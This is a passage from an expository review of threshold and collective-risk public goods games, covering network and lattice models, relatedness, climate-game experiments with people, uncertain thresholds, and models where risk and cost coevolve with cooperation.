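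Local interaction can reduce cooperation in threshold public goods games. In *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, Mikkelsen and Bach (2016) simulated 300 players. Each player contributed with some probability and adjusted it based on the payoffs of the cooperators and defectors they met. On most networks, cooperation collapsed at a lower cost of cooperating than it did with full mixing. The decline was strongest when players were arranged in a ring and interacted only with their nearest neighbours.

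Mikkelsen and Bach attribute this to each player meeting few different people when neighbours share the same neighbours. Players then behave as if they belonged to a much smaller, fully mixed population, and small populations favour defectors. A network can therefore lower the highest cost at which a coexistence point exists, even if it helps cooperators in the linear game.

### Lattices where near misses count

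A lattice is a grid on which players interact with those next to them. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, put 10,000 players on one, each in five overlapping groups of five. In the standard collective-risk dilemma, missing the target by one contributor is as dangerous as having no contributors. In their model, a group with S cooperators and a target of T faces the risk

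r = tanh[h(T − S)] if S is below T, and 0 otherwise

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, and h sets how strongly the risk reacts to a shortfall. If all five members must cooperate (T = 4.5) and one does not, the risk is 5% with weak feedback (h = 0.1), 38% with intermediate feedback (h = 0.8) and almost 100% with strong feedback (h = 10).

At a moderate target, stronger feedback produced more cooperation. At the strictest target, intermediate feedback led to full cooperation, while weak and strong feedback led to defection. The gains from switching explain much of this pattern, which Chen and colleagues call paradoxical. The table applies their risk function to a well-mixed population in which contributors always lose c = 0.2.

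| Cooperators needed | Feedback | Rest points in a well-mixed population | Result on the lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (T = 2.6) | Weak | All defect | All defect |
| 3 of 5 | Intermediate | Barrier at 8%, coexistence at 63% | Some cooperation |
| 3 of 5 | Strong | Barrier at 24%, coexistence at 76% | More cooperation |
| 5 of 5 (T = 4.5) | Weak | All defect | All defect |
| 5 of 5 | Intermediate | Barrier at 51%, then all cooperate | All cooperate |
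| 5 of 5 | Strong | Barrier at 67%, then all cooperate | All defect |

With weak feedback, no contribution lowers the risk by as much as it costs. With strong feedback, only the contribution that reaches the target lowers the risk, which raises both the barrier and the coexistence point. At the strictest target, the coexistence point is already at full cooperation, so only the barrier can rise. The simulations began with half of the players cooperating, which is close to the barrier for intermediate feedback and well below the one for strong feedback.

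On a lattice, cooperators can also get past the barrier because a patch with more cooperators than average can grow outwards. With intermediate feedback, cooperators on the patch's edge narrowly miss their targets but still earn more than the defectors they face, but with strong feedback these edge cooperators lose almost everything. A player is then safe in all five of its groups only if the twelve other players in them all cooperate, so patches with exposed edges shrink.

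### Moving away from risk

*Risk-driven migration and the collective-risk social dilemma* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) presents a companion model in which players can leave their groups. Some lattice sites are empty, and each player has up to eight neighbours. The target is a fixed fraction of the players present. Players move to a neighbouring empty site with a probability equal to the average risk they face, so failing groups break up and successful ones stay together.

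Risk-driven migration always led to more cooperation than migration at a fixed rate, and high fixed rates were especially harmful. Clusters of defectors break up because every member is at risk, while cooperators who have reached their target stay where they are.

Thinly spread cooperators did better than compact clusters unless the target was very high. A compact cluster has more contributors than it needs, so a defector who enters it can benefit without causing the group to fail. In a thinner patch, groups only just reach their targets, so each cooperator is more likely to be pivotal, and a single defector can cause a loss that the defector also suffers.

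Cooperation was most common at intermediate population densities. When the lattice was nearly full, there was no room for thin patches, and when it was nearly empty, cooperators rarely found enough partners to form a patch. Moving is therefore an advantage only when there is free space nearby, which a neighbourhood or a bacterial colony may have but a group of countries does not.

### Relatives in the same group

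Assortment changes the gain function directly. If relatives tend to share groups, a gene for contributing also benefits when relatives receive the good. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in spatially structured populations*, therefore add to a player's own gain from switching the gains of all co-players, multiplied by a relatedness coefficient κ. In a public goods game in which an extra contributor adds the same amount to every member's benefit, the combined gain is

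[1 + κ(N − 1)]·(extra benefit per member) − c

Relatedness thus has the same effect as dividing the cost by 1 + κ(N − 1). Any result for unrelated players also applies to related players at this lower cost, which lowers a barrier and raises a coexistence point.

In the earlier synergy example for groups of five (w = 1.2), the barrier falls from 29% to 14% at κ = 0.03 and disappears at κ = 0.0625. Even weak relatedness can remove the barrier here because a lone contributor loses only 0.2.

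The coefficient κ also accounts for competition between relatives, so living among relatives is not enough by itself to favour cooperation. *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann, 2014), an earlier version of this work, gives a formula for κ in small groups linked by migration. If each group has five adults, half of them survive to the next generation and a tenth of offspring migrate, κ is 0.085, which is enough to remove the barrier in the synergy example. If no adults survive, κ is zero however few offspring migrate, because the extra competition between relatives cancels the benefit of the help they receive.

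Relatedness can also create a barrier when only defectors benefit from the good, as with the *Salmonella* cells that die while releasing toxins. Related cells can reach a coexistence point, but they must first pass a barrier if returns increase steeply and the cost is intermediate. Archetti and Scheuring describe the measured returns as diminishing, but Peña and colleagues point to measurements from the same 2008 study in which inflammation rises faster than the release of toxins.

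For a step good that needs at least two contributors, this form of relatedness lowers the barrier but never removes it. With N = 5, M = 3 and c/B = 0.2, the barrier falls from 24% to 12% at κ = 0.5 and to 9% at κ = 1. The barrier persists because relatives in the model have almost the same probability of contributing but act independently. When that probability is close to zero, three relatives hardly ever contribute at once.

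The result changes if relatives share an all-or-nothing strategy. Suppose that a fraction a of groups consist of a single family, whose members all cooperate or all defect, and that the other groups form at random. A cooperator in a family group always gets B, and a defector in one gets nothing, so

g(x) = B·[a + (1 − a)·p(x)] − c

where p(x) is the pivotal probability. For the same good, the rest points are as follows.

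| Groups made up of one family | Cheap contributions (c/B = 0.2) | Expensive contributions (c/B = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Barrier 24%, coexistence 76% | All defect |
| 5% | Barrier 20%, coexistence 80% | Barrier 45%, coexistence 55% |
| 10% | Barrier 16%, coexistence 84% | Barrier 38%, coexistence 62% |
| 20% | All cooperate | Barrier 29%, coexistence 71% |
| 40% | All cooperate | All cooperate |

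The barrier disappears once a reaches c/B, because cooperators then earn enough in family groups to cover the cost of contributing in other groups. The difference from the κ model shows why *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) warns that a single assortment number is not enough for nonlinear games, where the outcome depends on how often each possible group occurs. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) describes a general theory of nonlinear cooperation as still being developed.

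*Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) uses this mechanism to explain how people came to cooperate with strangers. In its model, groups form one member at a time, and recruits are often relatives. Cooperation first spreads while groups consist mostly of family. It can then survive as strangers join, because the share of cooperators is already above the barrier.

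The table shows both histories described. As family groups gradually disappear, cooperation settles at 76% if the cost of contributing is low. If the cost is high, cooperation collapses once fewer than about 4% of groups are families. Cooperators can then invade again only if families make up more than 40% of groups.

Kristensen and colleagues compared three ways of recruiting members. Cooperation did best when a single leader recruited everyone, which produces larger families within groups than letting any member recruit. They support their account with the S-shaped benefits of hunting and the tendency of people in laboratory games to contribute more when others do. Both fit the model, but people may also match others' contributions out of fairness, so matching does not show that cooperation began among relatives.

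## Experiments with people on risk and uncertain thresholds

In the first collective-risk experiment, in 2008, Milinski and co-workers gave €40 to each player in 30 groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account and then saw what the others had given. If the account held at least €120 after the last round, the players took home whatever they had kept. If the account held less, they lost all the money they had kept with a probability they knew from the start, which was 90% in ten of the groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the rest. Players did not get their contributions back in either case.

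The target comes to €20 per player, half of the endowment, so a fair share is €2 in every round.

| Chance of losing everything | Each player's earnings if all give €20 | Average earnings if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 | Average total per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 | €118.2 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 | €92.2 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 | €73.0 |

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the equilibria of this game, the outcomes in which no player can raise their average earnings by changing their own total. Everyone giving nothing is always an equilibrium. Reaching the target is also an equilibrium if the group gives exactly €120 and no player gives more than the risk times €40. Six players can meet both conditions only if the risk is at least 50%.

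The evolutionary model makes a similar prediction. Suppose players either give €20 or nothing, so that all six must give. The barrier is then at the share of givers x for which x⁵ = (1 − r)/r, where r is the risk. (For pairs the exponent is 1, which gives the barrier that Hilbe and colleagues found.) At 90% risk the barrier is at 64%. At 50% it is at 100%, so giving cannot spread, and at 10% no share of givers is high enough for giving to spread.

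Groups succeeded more often when the risk was higher, but they did not behave as these models describe. In the all-or-nothing model, a group that fails is at least €20 short, because at least one player has given nothing. At 90% risk, the real groups that failed came much closer. The five successful groups collected at least €120 each, so the five that failed averaged at most €116.40. Failing by a few euros is almost the worst possible result, because each player has paid nearly €20 and can expect to keep about €2, whereas players in a group that gives nothing can expect to keep €4 each.

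The other mismatch is at 10% risk, where both models predict no contributions but the groups collected 61% of the target. An average player gave €12 and kept €28, which left an expected €25 after allowing for the risk. That is €11 less than a player in a group of non-contributors would have expected. Some players may have been generous or valued the cause. In several later versions of the game, the experimenters spent the climate account on trees or emission certificates, which makes a contribution worth something even if the group fails.

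Players can also split contributions evenly out of habit, with little regard to the stakes. Huynh and colleagues had copies of five commercial language models play the game at eleven risk levels. Four of the five models gave roughly the fair share at every positive risk, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. People did respond to the risk, but when it was low they too gave far more than self-interest can explain.

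### Repeating the 90% treatment

Ten groups per treatment is a small sample, but other laboratories have since repeated the high-risk version.

| Experiment | What players lose if the group fails | Groups that reached the target | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and co-workers, 2008 | Everything, with 90% probability | 5 of 10 | 118.2 |
| Hagel and colleagues, 2017 | Everything, with 90% probability | 7 of 11 | 119.8 |
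| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | 90% of what they kept, for certain | 15 of 17 | 121.9 |

Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke (2017) reported the first repeat in *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk*. The average was almost the same, and the groups that missed the target again fell just short of it. All four of these groups then lost their savings.

Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, replaced the lottery with a guaranteed loss of 90%. A player who cares only about average earnings should treat the two alike, yet nearly every group succeeded. A guaranteed loss may motivate people more than a gamble, but players also saw their group's running total after each round, which makes it easier to avoid missing the threshold by a few tokens.

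The experiment mainly tested whether other dangers in people's lives weaken cooperation. In one treatment, players had a 20% chance of losing everything even if the group succeeded, and in another they had the same risk with higher payments to make up for it. In these treatments, 15 of 17 and 17 of 18 groups succeeded, so this background risk made no visible difference. But nearly all groups succeeded in every treatment, so the design could have detected only a large effect.

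In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti ran the 90% game with 540 students in Nottingham, who played for pounds. Thirty groups played the usual version. In another thirty, every player lost £1 each time the group was behind schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the last thirty, these losses grew from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Keeping to the schedule cost nothing extra, since the money counted towards the final target, but only 9 groups with the constant loss and 12 with the growing loss met all four intermediate targets. The final success rate was about the same in all three treatments.

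Milinski and Innocenti attribute this to differences between players. In the usual version, 65 of 180 players gave less than £20, and interim losses hardly changed that number. Players' first-round choices predicted their totals fairly well (correlations between 0.53 and 0.61). More generous players usually covered the shortfall, but they rarely could in groups with four or five low contributors. In one exception, two players gave £40 and £28 to rescue a group with four low contributors.

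The paper calls everyone who gave less than £20 an "extortioner", but the data don't fully support that label. It applies to a player who gave £18 as well as one who gave nothing, and the totals don't show whether a low contributor was counting on the others to pay or had given up on them doing so.

### Unequal players and pledges

Countries differ in wealth and can announce what they intend to do. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added both features to the game in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, which tested 240 students at a risk of 50%.

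A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the equal treatments, it took €2 per round from everyone. In the unequal ones, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the first three began round 4 with €28 and the others with €40. The climate account held €36 in both cases, but in the unequal treatments the poorer players had contributed all of it. In half of the groups, players also made nonbinding pledges about how much they would give, once before round 4 and again after round 7.

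| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality changes who has a reason to contribute. If everyone gives €2 in each of the remaining seven rounds, a rich player ends with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody gives. A poor player can expect €14 either way. Poor players therefore gain nothing from an equal split from round 4 onwards, and the rich must pay more if everyone is to gain. The rich did pay more in the successful unequal groups, and by the end rich and poor had each given about €20. In the groups that failed, the rich had given €12.83 and the poor €18.17.

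By round 4, rich players were already giving more in groups that later succeeded (€3.17 on average) than in groups that later failed (€2.06). The early gifts may not have caused the success, because players who are generous in round 4 are probably generous later as well. After the game, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more.

With ten groups per cell, the evidence that pledges help is stronger than the evidence on inequality. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about one time in six for inequality (5 successes against 2) and about one time in eighteen for pledges (13 successes with them against 7 without).

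### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

In all these games, players know exactly how much the group must collect. A real threshold, such as the point at which an ice sheet becomes unstable, may lie anywhere within a wide range.

For a step good, let q(M) be the probability that the threshold turns out to be M. The pivotal probability becomes an average over the possible thresholds:

p(x) = sum over M of q(M) · (chance that exactly M − 1 co-players contribute)

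Suppose every threshold from 1 to N is equally likely. However many co-players contribute, exactly one threshold makes the next contribution decisive, and it has probability 1/N. The pivotal probability is therefore 1/N at every x, with no peak, and the step good becomes a linear game with F = B/c. A player gains by contributing only if the benefit B exceeds N times the cost.

The effect of narrowing the range of possible thresholds depends on the cost. The table shows the barrier and the coexistence point in groups of five when the threshold is certain to be three, when it is equally likely to be two, three or four, and when it can be any number from one to five.

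| Cost c/B | Threshold is 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20% and 80% | 14% and 86% | All cooperate |
| 0.25 | 29% and 71% | 30% and 70% | All defect |
| 0.30 | 34% and 66% | All defect | All defect |

Uncertainty about the threshold helps cooperation when contributing costs little. If a player expects four others to contribute, a fifth contribution is useless when the threshold is known to be three, but it may be needed when the threshold could be five. When contributing costs a lot, uncertainty hurts cooperation, because players need a high probability that their contribution is pivotal, and only a known threshold provides that. In both cases, an uncertain threshold acts like a smooth benefit curve, because the expected benefit with k contributors is B times the probability that the threshold is k or lower.

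Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, apply this reasoning to groups of eight in which contributing costs a tenth of the endowment. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from zero to eight, the pivotal probability is 1/9, and contributing raises a player's expected payoff only if the risk is above 0.9. If the threshold is known to be four, a population that starts above the barrier can sustain cooperation at any risk above 0.34. At a risk of 0.9, the model has a barrier when intermediate or high thresholds are the most likely, but not when low ones are.

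### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the damage. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

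When players know the threshold, the game has a good equilibrium in which each player buys 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, for €6. A player who bought none would save €6 but lose €15.75. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone buys nothing.

The other treatments made the loss uncertain (anything from €10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (anything from 100 to 200 chips), or both. All values within a range were equally likely, and a spinning wheel picked one after the players had decided. The average loss and the average threshold were the same as before.

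An uncertain loss does not change players' incentives, because only the average loss enters their expected earnings. The same is true of the random risk in the model by Zhou and colleagues, if players never learn its value. An uncertain threshold does change the incentives. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Each chip also pays every player €0.05, so a player who buys one for €1 gets back €0.20. The group as a whole gets €2, so it would do best to buy all 200. Below 100 chips, an extra chip does not affect the chance of catastrophe, and even a cheap one costs the buyer more than it returns to them.

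Before buying, every player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

| What was uncertain | Average proposed target | Average pledge per player | Average chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
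| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but the wheel spin resulted in catastrophe for all of them. Two groups with a known threshold failed, each because one player bought far fewer chips than pledged.

Players also kept their pledges more often when they knew the threshold. When it was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged, and when the loss was uncertain too, 75% did. Players who did not know the threshold proposed a higher target than those who did, but then bought about half as many chips.

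Still, 77 chips is well above the predicted contribution of zero. To test whether the threat of catastrophe explained this, *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared these results with those of ten groups that played without any threshold and bought 49 chips on average. The threat therefore led players to buy more chips, but the extra chips only raised the €0.05 payments and left the catastrophe almost certain.

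### How narrow the range must be

In the chip game, an expensive chip saves its buyer €15 divided by the width of the threshold range, plus €0.05. This exceeds the chip's €1 price only if the range spans less than about 16 chips, for example from 143 to 157. Buying enough chips to be safe is an equilibrium with a range of 15 chips but not with a range of 17, because expensive chips are then not worth their price to the buyer and cheap chips alone cannot reach the threshold. Halving the original range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not make buying enough an equilibrium. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, a further experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2014 confirmed that cooperation returns only when the threshold lies within a small range.

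Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues ran a ten-round game in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*. Every group succeeded when the threshold was known, but uncertainty about it generally lowered success, most of all when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better under uncertainty if their members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

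Uncertainty does less harm when every contribution lowers the risk. Hagel and colleagues tested this with a risk that fell linearly from 90% when the account was empty to zero at €120. Players knew how the risk fell, but their odds were the same as if a threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €120, with a 90% chance of loss below it. Self-interested players would collect only about €23 in this game, and a group would earn the most at €113. The eleven groups collected €87 on average. None reached €120, but players took home an average of €16.80, compared with €12.40 under the sharp threshold, where a narrow miss left the risk at 90%.

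This differs from the chip game mainly in where the uncertainty starts. The first euro in the climate account reduced the risk of loss, whereas the first 100 chips did not. The contrast suggests that a wide range of possible thresholds is most harmful when even its lower end requires large contributions. However, the two experiments also differ in group size, number of rounds and other ways, so comparing them can't settle this.

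Players might also pay to learn the threshold. Fernández Domingos and colleagues define the value of this information as the most a player would pay for it before deciding whether to contribute. In the example with groups of five, suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, half of the population contributes, and c/B is 0.25. An uninformed player should not contribute. An informed player gains only if the threshold is three, when the chance of being pivotal is 0.375 and the gain is 0.125 B. This happens one time in five, so the information is worth 0.025 B, a tenth of the cost of contributing. Information can never be worth more than a contribution costs, because at best it prevents a wasted contribution or prompts a useful one.

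In the simulations, more groups succeeded when information cost a tenth as much as contributing, and fewer when it cost the same. If buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation emerged at lower risks, although each player would rather someone else bought the information. False reports of a very low threshold reduced success, especially when they came from well-connected players.

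In an experiment by Stangenberg and Xu (2025), *You Know, So I Know!*, players could buy private signals about an uncertain threshold. Groups provided the good 12 percentage points more often with this option than without it, and another 11 points more often when players could also see who had bought a signal. The second gain arose mainly when both players had bought one. Knowing that the partner is informed helps because each player then has more reason to expect the other to aim for the same total.

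Free information about a threshold can arrive too late for a group to act on it. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) recruited 750 people online for a ten-round game in groups of five, each with 40 tokens. Some groups initially knew only that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, and learned after round 5 that it lay between 145 and 155. A group can contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that has contributed fewer than 45 by the end of round 5 cannot reach even the lower end of the new range.

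### What a one-shot model leaves out

In the one-shot evolutionary model, players choose without knowing what the others will do. In a ten-round game with visible contributions, they learn more about the outcome each round, and the money they have already given no longer affects their choice.

This changes the risk at which contributing becomes worthwhile. Suppose all six players in the 2008 game have given €2 in every round so far, and the group will fail if any of them stops. A player who continues ends with €20. A player who stops after t rounds has €40 − 2t left but may lose it, so continuing has a higher expected payoff if the risk is above 1 − 20/(40 − 2t).

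| Rounds completed at €2 each | Lowest risk at which it pays to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 9 | 9% |

A group that stays on schedule for nine rounds has a reason to finish even at a risk of 10%. The difficulty is at the start, when players know least about one another. This may also explain why half of the equal groups without pledges succeeded in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, compared with one in ten groups at the same risk in the 2008 experiment. The computer had already made three rounds of fair contributions for Tavoni's groups, which moved the game from the first row of the table to the second.

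Falling behind has the opposite effect. Six players can add at most €24 in a round, so, unlike in a one-shot model, a group can fall too far behind to succeed. If it has less than €96 after nine rounds, anything it gives in the last round is wasted.

Players in the laboratory can also make up for one another, for example by responding to a co-player's €0 with €4. In the one-shot model with a threshold of M contributors, nobody can fill the gap a defector leaves. This is why failing groups often miss by a few euros, and why low contributors can do well without making the group fail. The repeated models of Hilbe and colleagues and of Abou Chakra and Traulsen allow such responses, and both predict that at high risk players will hold back early and give late. Milinski and Innocenti's 30 ordinary groups stayed below £12 per round until round 8, but they still gave something, unlike the dominant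 simulated players, who gave nothing for five rounds.

Learning is the hardest difference to remove between the models and the experiments. The barrier and the coexistence point describe where a population ends up after its members have copied successful players many times, but participants in most of these experiments play one game for money. Their success rates therefore reflect the habits and expectations they bring to the laboratory. The 50% success rate at 90% risk and the €73 total at 10% risk do not show where the same people would settle with experience.

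*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes an experiment, run in Spain in 2018 and again in 2020, in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Each player received 100 points a day, and each group had to spend a total of 300 to avoid the risk of losing that day's earnings. The first study concluded that collective risk promotes cooperation and changes social norms. The second compared behaviour before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. FORRT's replication record, listed under the title *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, reports that contributions, success rates and views of how much people should give were much the same in both periods.

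## When risk, resources or rules change with cooperation

In most of the models so far, the risk, the cost and the return on a contribution stay fixed while the share of cooperators changes. In reality they often depend on how people behave. Countries that cut emissions lower the risk that other countries face, and fishers who catch less leave more fish for everyone.

Modellers capture this with a second equation. If e is the changing quantity, such as the risk, then

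dx/dt = x(1 − x)·g(x, e)

de/dt = h(x, e)

The state of the population is now a point on a plane, with x on one axis and e on the other. The population can cycle forever, whereas with x alone it could only move towards a rest point. There can be several stable states that differ in e as well as in x, and the coordination barrier becomes a curve. Cooperation can also collapse from a level that would be stable if e were fixed.

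### Risk that falls as cooperation rises

Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, start from the collective-risk dilemma with an endowment of 1 and let the risk r change:

ε·dx/dt = x(1 − x)[r·p(x) − c]

dr/dt = r(1 − r)[u(1 − x) − x]

p(x) is the pivotal probability. Defectors raise the risk at rate u, and cooperators lower it at rate 1. When ε is small, strategies change much faster than the risk.

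The risk stops changing when the share of cooperators is x = u/(1 + u), so any rest point with a risk between 0 and 1 must have that share. Cooperating and defecting must also be equally profitable there, so the risk is r = c/p(x), where p(x) is the pivotal probability. The rest point is stable only if x is above (M − 1)/(N − 1), where p(x) peaks. In the standard game with N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1, the peak is at 40%, so stability requires u to exceed 2/3.

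| Rate u | Share of cooperators at which risk stops changing | Stable state with cooperators | Risk in that state | Groups that succeed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | None | – | – | – |
| 1 | 50% | 50% cooperate | 32% | 66% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 67% | 67% cooperate | 61% | 90% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 80% | 74% cooperate | 100% | 95% | 0.88 |

Cooperation does better when defection raises the risk quickly. At u = 0.5, the risk starts falling as soon as a third of the population cooperates. It keeps falling until it is too low to sustain cooperation, and by the time the risk has risen again, too few cooperators are left for cooperation to recover. At u = 4, the risk climbs to its maximum and stays there, so the population settles where it would at a fixed risk of 1.

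Lowering the cost c reduces the risk but does not increase the share of cooperators, which depends only on u. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.05 at u = 2, the risk falls from 61% to 30% and people are better off, but the share of cooperators stays at 67%.

Full defection at maximum risk is stable for every u. Whether a population ends there depends on its starting point and on how fast the risk changes relative to strategies. Suppose 25% cooperate, the risk is 0.3 and u = 2. The barrier at that risk is 34%, so cooperation dies out if strategies change much faster than the risk. If the risk changes much faster, it reaches its maximum while nearly 25% still cooperate. The barrier is then only 12%, so cooperation recovers.

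Liu and colleagues also report a stable cycle in which cooperation and risk rise and fall together, at exactly u = (M − 1)/(N − M). Their evidence is a Lyapunov coefficient, a number that is negative if nearby paths close in on the cycle. They calculate it as −0.000000014, but the exact value is zero. In the standard game with u = 2/3 and ε = 0.1, the quantity

((1 − r)/r)³/(3·p(x)) + 10·(2/r − 1/(2r²) + ln r)

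stays constant along every path, as differentiating it confirms. The rest point is therefore surrounded by many nested cycles, and the starting point determines which one the population follows. None of them attracts its neighbours, and a slight change in u turns the cycles close to the rest point into spirals. No real population would have exactly the required u, so this model gives little reason to expect lasting cycles.

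### Rich and poor countries

Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, make the risk depend directly on the share η of groups that reach their target:

r = (1 − η)^σ

The model has no separate equation for the risk, because the risk adjusts immediately. If σ is below 1, the risk stays high until nearly all groups succeed.

Their population has 40 rich countries with an endowment of 2.5 each and 160 poor ones with 0.625. Cooperators give a tenth of their endowment. Each group of six must collect 0.3, so one rich and one poor cooperator are enough, but a group without a rich cooperator needs five poor ones. With σ = 0.5, the population spends most of its time near a state in which about 83% of the rich and 78% of the poor cooperate, and 84% of groups succeed.

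Pacheco and Santos's formula gives a risk of about 40% when 84% of groups succeed and σ is 0.5, but they put the risk below 10% and consider it counterintuitive that so much cooperation survives. The higher figure fits their report that a fixed risk would have to exceed 25% to produce the same success. It also removes most of the puzzle, since the risk remains substantial because one group in six still fails.

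The value of σ matters for rich countries but hardly at all for poor ones, probably because countries in the model compare payoffs in absolute terms and a rich country can lose four times as much.

If countries copy only others in their own wealth class, the rich keep cooperating, but only about a quarter of the poor do, and success falls by 25%. Milder separation does not reduce success, and halfway separation slightly raises it. A few countries that always cooperate can undo most of the damage. If 10% of each class always cooperate under full separation, the number of poor cooperators rises from about 40 to about 135.

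Pacheco and Santos also test a point of no return, a success rate below which the risk drops to zero because contributing no longer helps. Without separation, cooperation survives even if this point is as high as 60%, since the success rate rarely falls that low. Under full separation, cooperation collapses once the point reaches 25%.

### Risk and cost changing together

Cooperation may also become cheaper as it spreads, for example because widespread investment improves clean technology. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, add a third equation, in which the cost moves between a lower limit cmin and an upper limit cmax:

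dc/dt = (cmax − c)(c − cmin)[k1(1 − x) − k2·x + k3·r − k4(1 − r)]

All four k's are positive, so defection and high risk raise the cost, while cooperation and low risk reduce it. The risk equation has the same form as before.

More cooperation lowers both the risk and the cost. Lower risk weakens the incentive to cooperate, so the risk feedback corrects itself, while lower cost strengthens the incentive, so the cost feedback reinforces itself. Wang and colleagues find that, as a result, no state with an intermediate cost is stable. The cost always ends up at one of its limits unless something keeps moving it.

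Full defection with maximum risk and maximum cost is always stable, and up to two cooperative states can be stable alongside it. In one example, with groups of eight, a threshold of five, an endowment of 2 and a cost between 0.1 and 0.3, solving the equations gives three stable states.

| Stable state | Cooperators | Risk | Cost | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full defection | 0% | 100% | 0.3 | 0 |
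| Expensive cooperation | 75% | 87% | 0.3 | 1.58 |
| Cheap cooperation | 75% | 29% | 0.1 | 1.86 |

The two cooperative states have the same share of cooperators because the ratio of cost to risk is the same in both. That share alone does not show that people are much better off in the second state.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect if it lasts until the population can reach a better state without it. As when risk is fixed, raising the threshold leads to more cooperators but leaves fewer starting points that lead to cooperation.

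They also study a variant in which a higher cost of cooperating lowers the risk. It can settle in a state with no cooperators, no risk and the maximum cost, or the risk and the cost can oscillate while everyone defects. These outcomes are hard to interpret because nobody is paying the cost that supposedly keeps the risk down.

### Returns and resources that respond to cooperation

The environment can also change how productive contributions are. In an earlier model, each group had a fixed chance of being synergistic. Jiang and colleagues let that chance depend on behaviour. Let y be the probability that a group has diminishing returns instead of synergy. With a cost of 1,

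g(x, y) = (F/N)[(1 − y)(1 + δx)^(N − 1) + y(1 − δx)^(N − 1)] − 1

dy/dt = εy(1 − y)[θx − (1 − x)]

Jiang and colleagues imagine a central authority that supports struggling groups and withdraws support when they do well. Cooperation therefore makes diminishing returns more likely, and defection makes synergy more likely. The parameter ε is how fast the environment changes, and θ measures how strongly cooperators worsen it compared with how strongly defectors improve it.

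For N = 5, δ = 0.5 and θ = 2, their conditions give five regimes.

| Multiplier F | Long-run outcome | Type of group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | All defect | All synergistic |
| 5 to 5.9 | Cooperation and returns cycle | Changing mix |
| 5.9 to 10.4 | 33% cooperate | Stable mix |
| 10.4 to 80 | Coexistence, with more cooperators as F rises | All with diminishing returns |
| Above 80 | All cooperate | All with diminishing returns |

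Strong synergy could make full cooperation stable in a fixed environment even when F was below N, but it cannot do so here because the synergy disappears as cooperation spreads.

These cycles occur over a range of parameters, unlike those in the model by Liu and colleagues. The range widens when both synergy and diminishing returns are strong, and shrinks as F or θ grows. To avoid swings, Jiang and colleagues recommend that policymakers regulate how sensitively conditions respond.

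But steadier conditions can mean less cooperation. Dividing the second equation by y(1 − y) shows that the share of cooperators averages exactly 1/(1 + θ) over a complete cycle. With F = 8 and δ = 0.5, the population cycles around an average of 67% cooperators when θ = 0.5, but settles at 50% when θ = 1 and at 22% when θ = 5.

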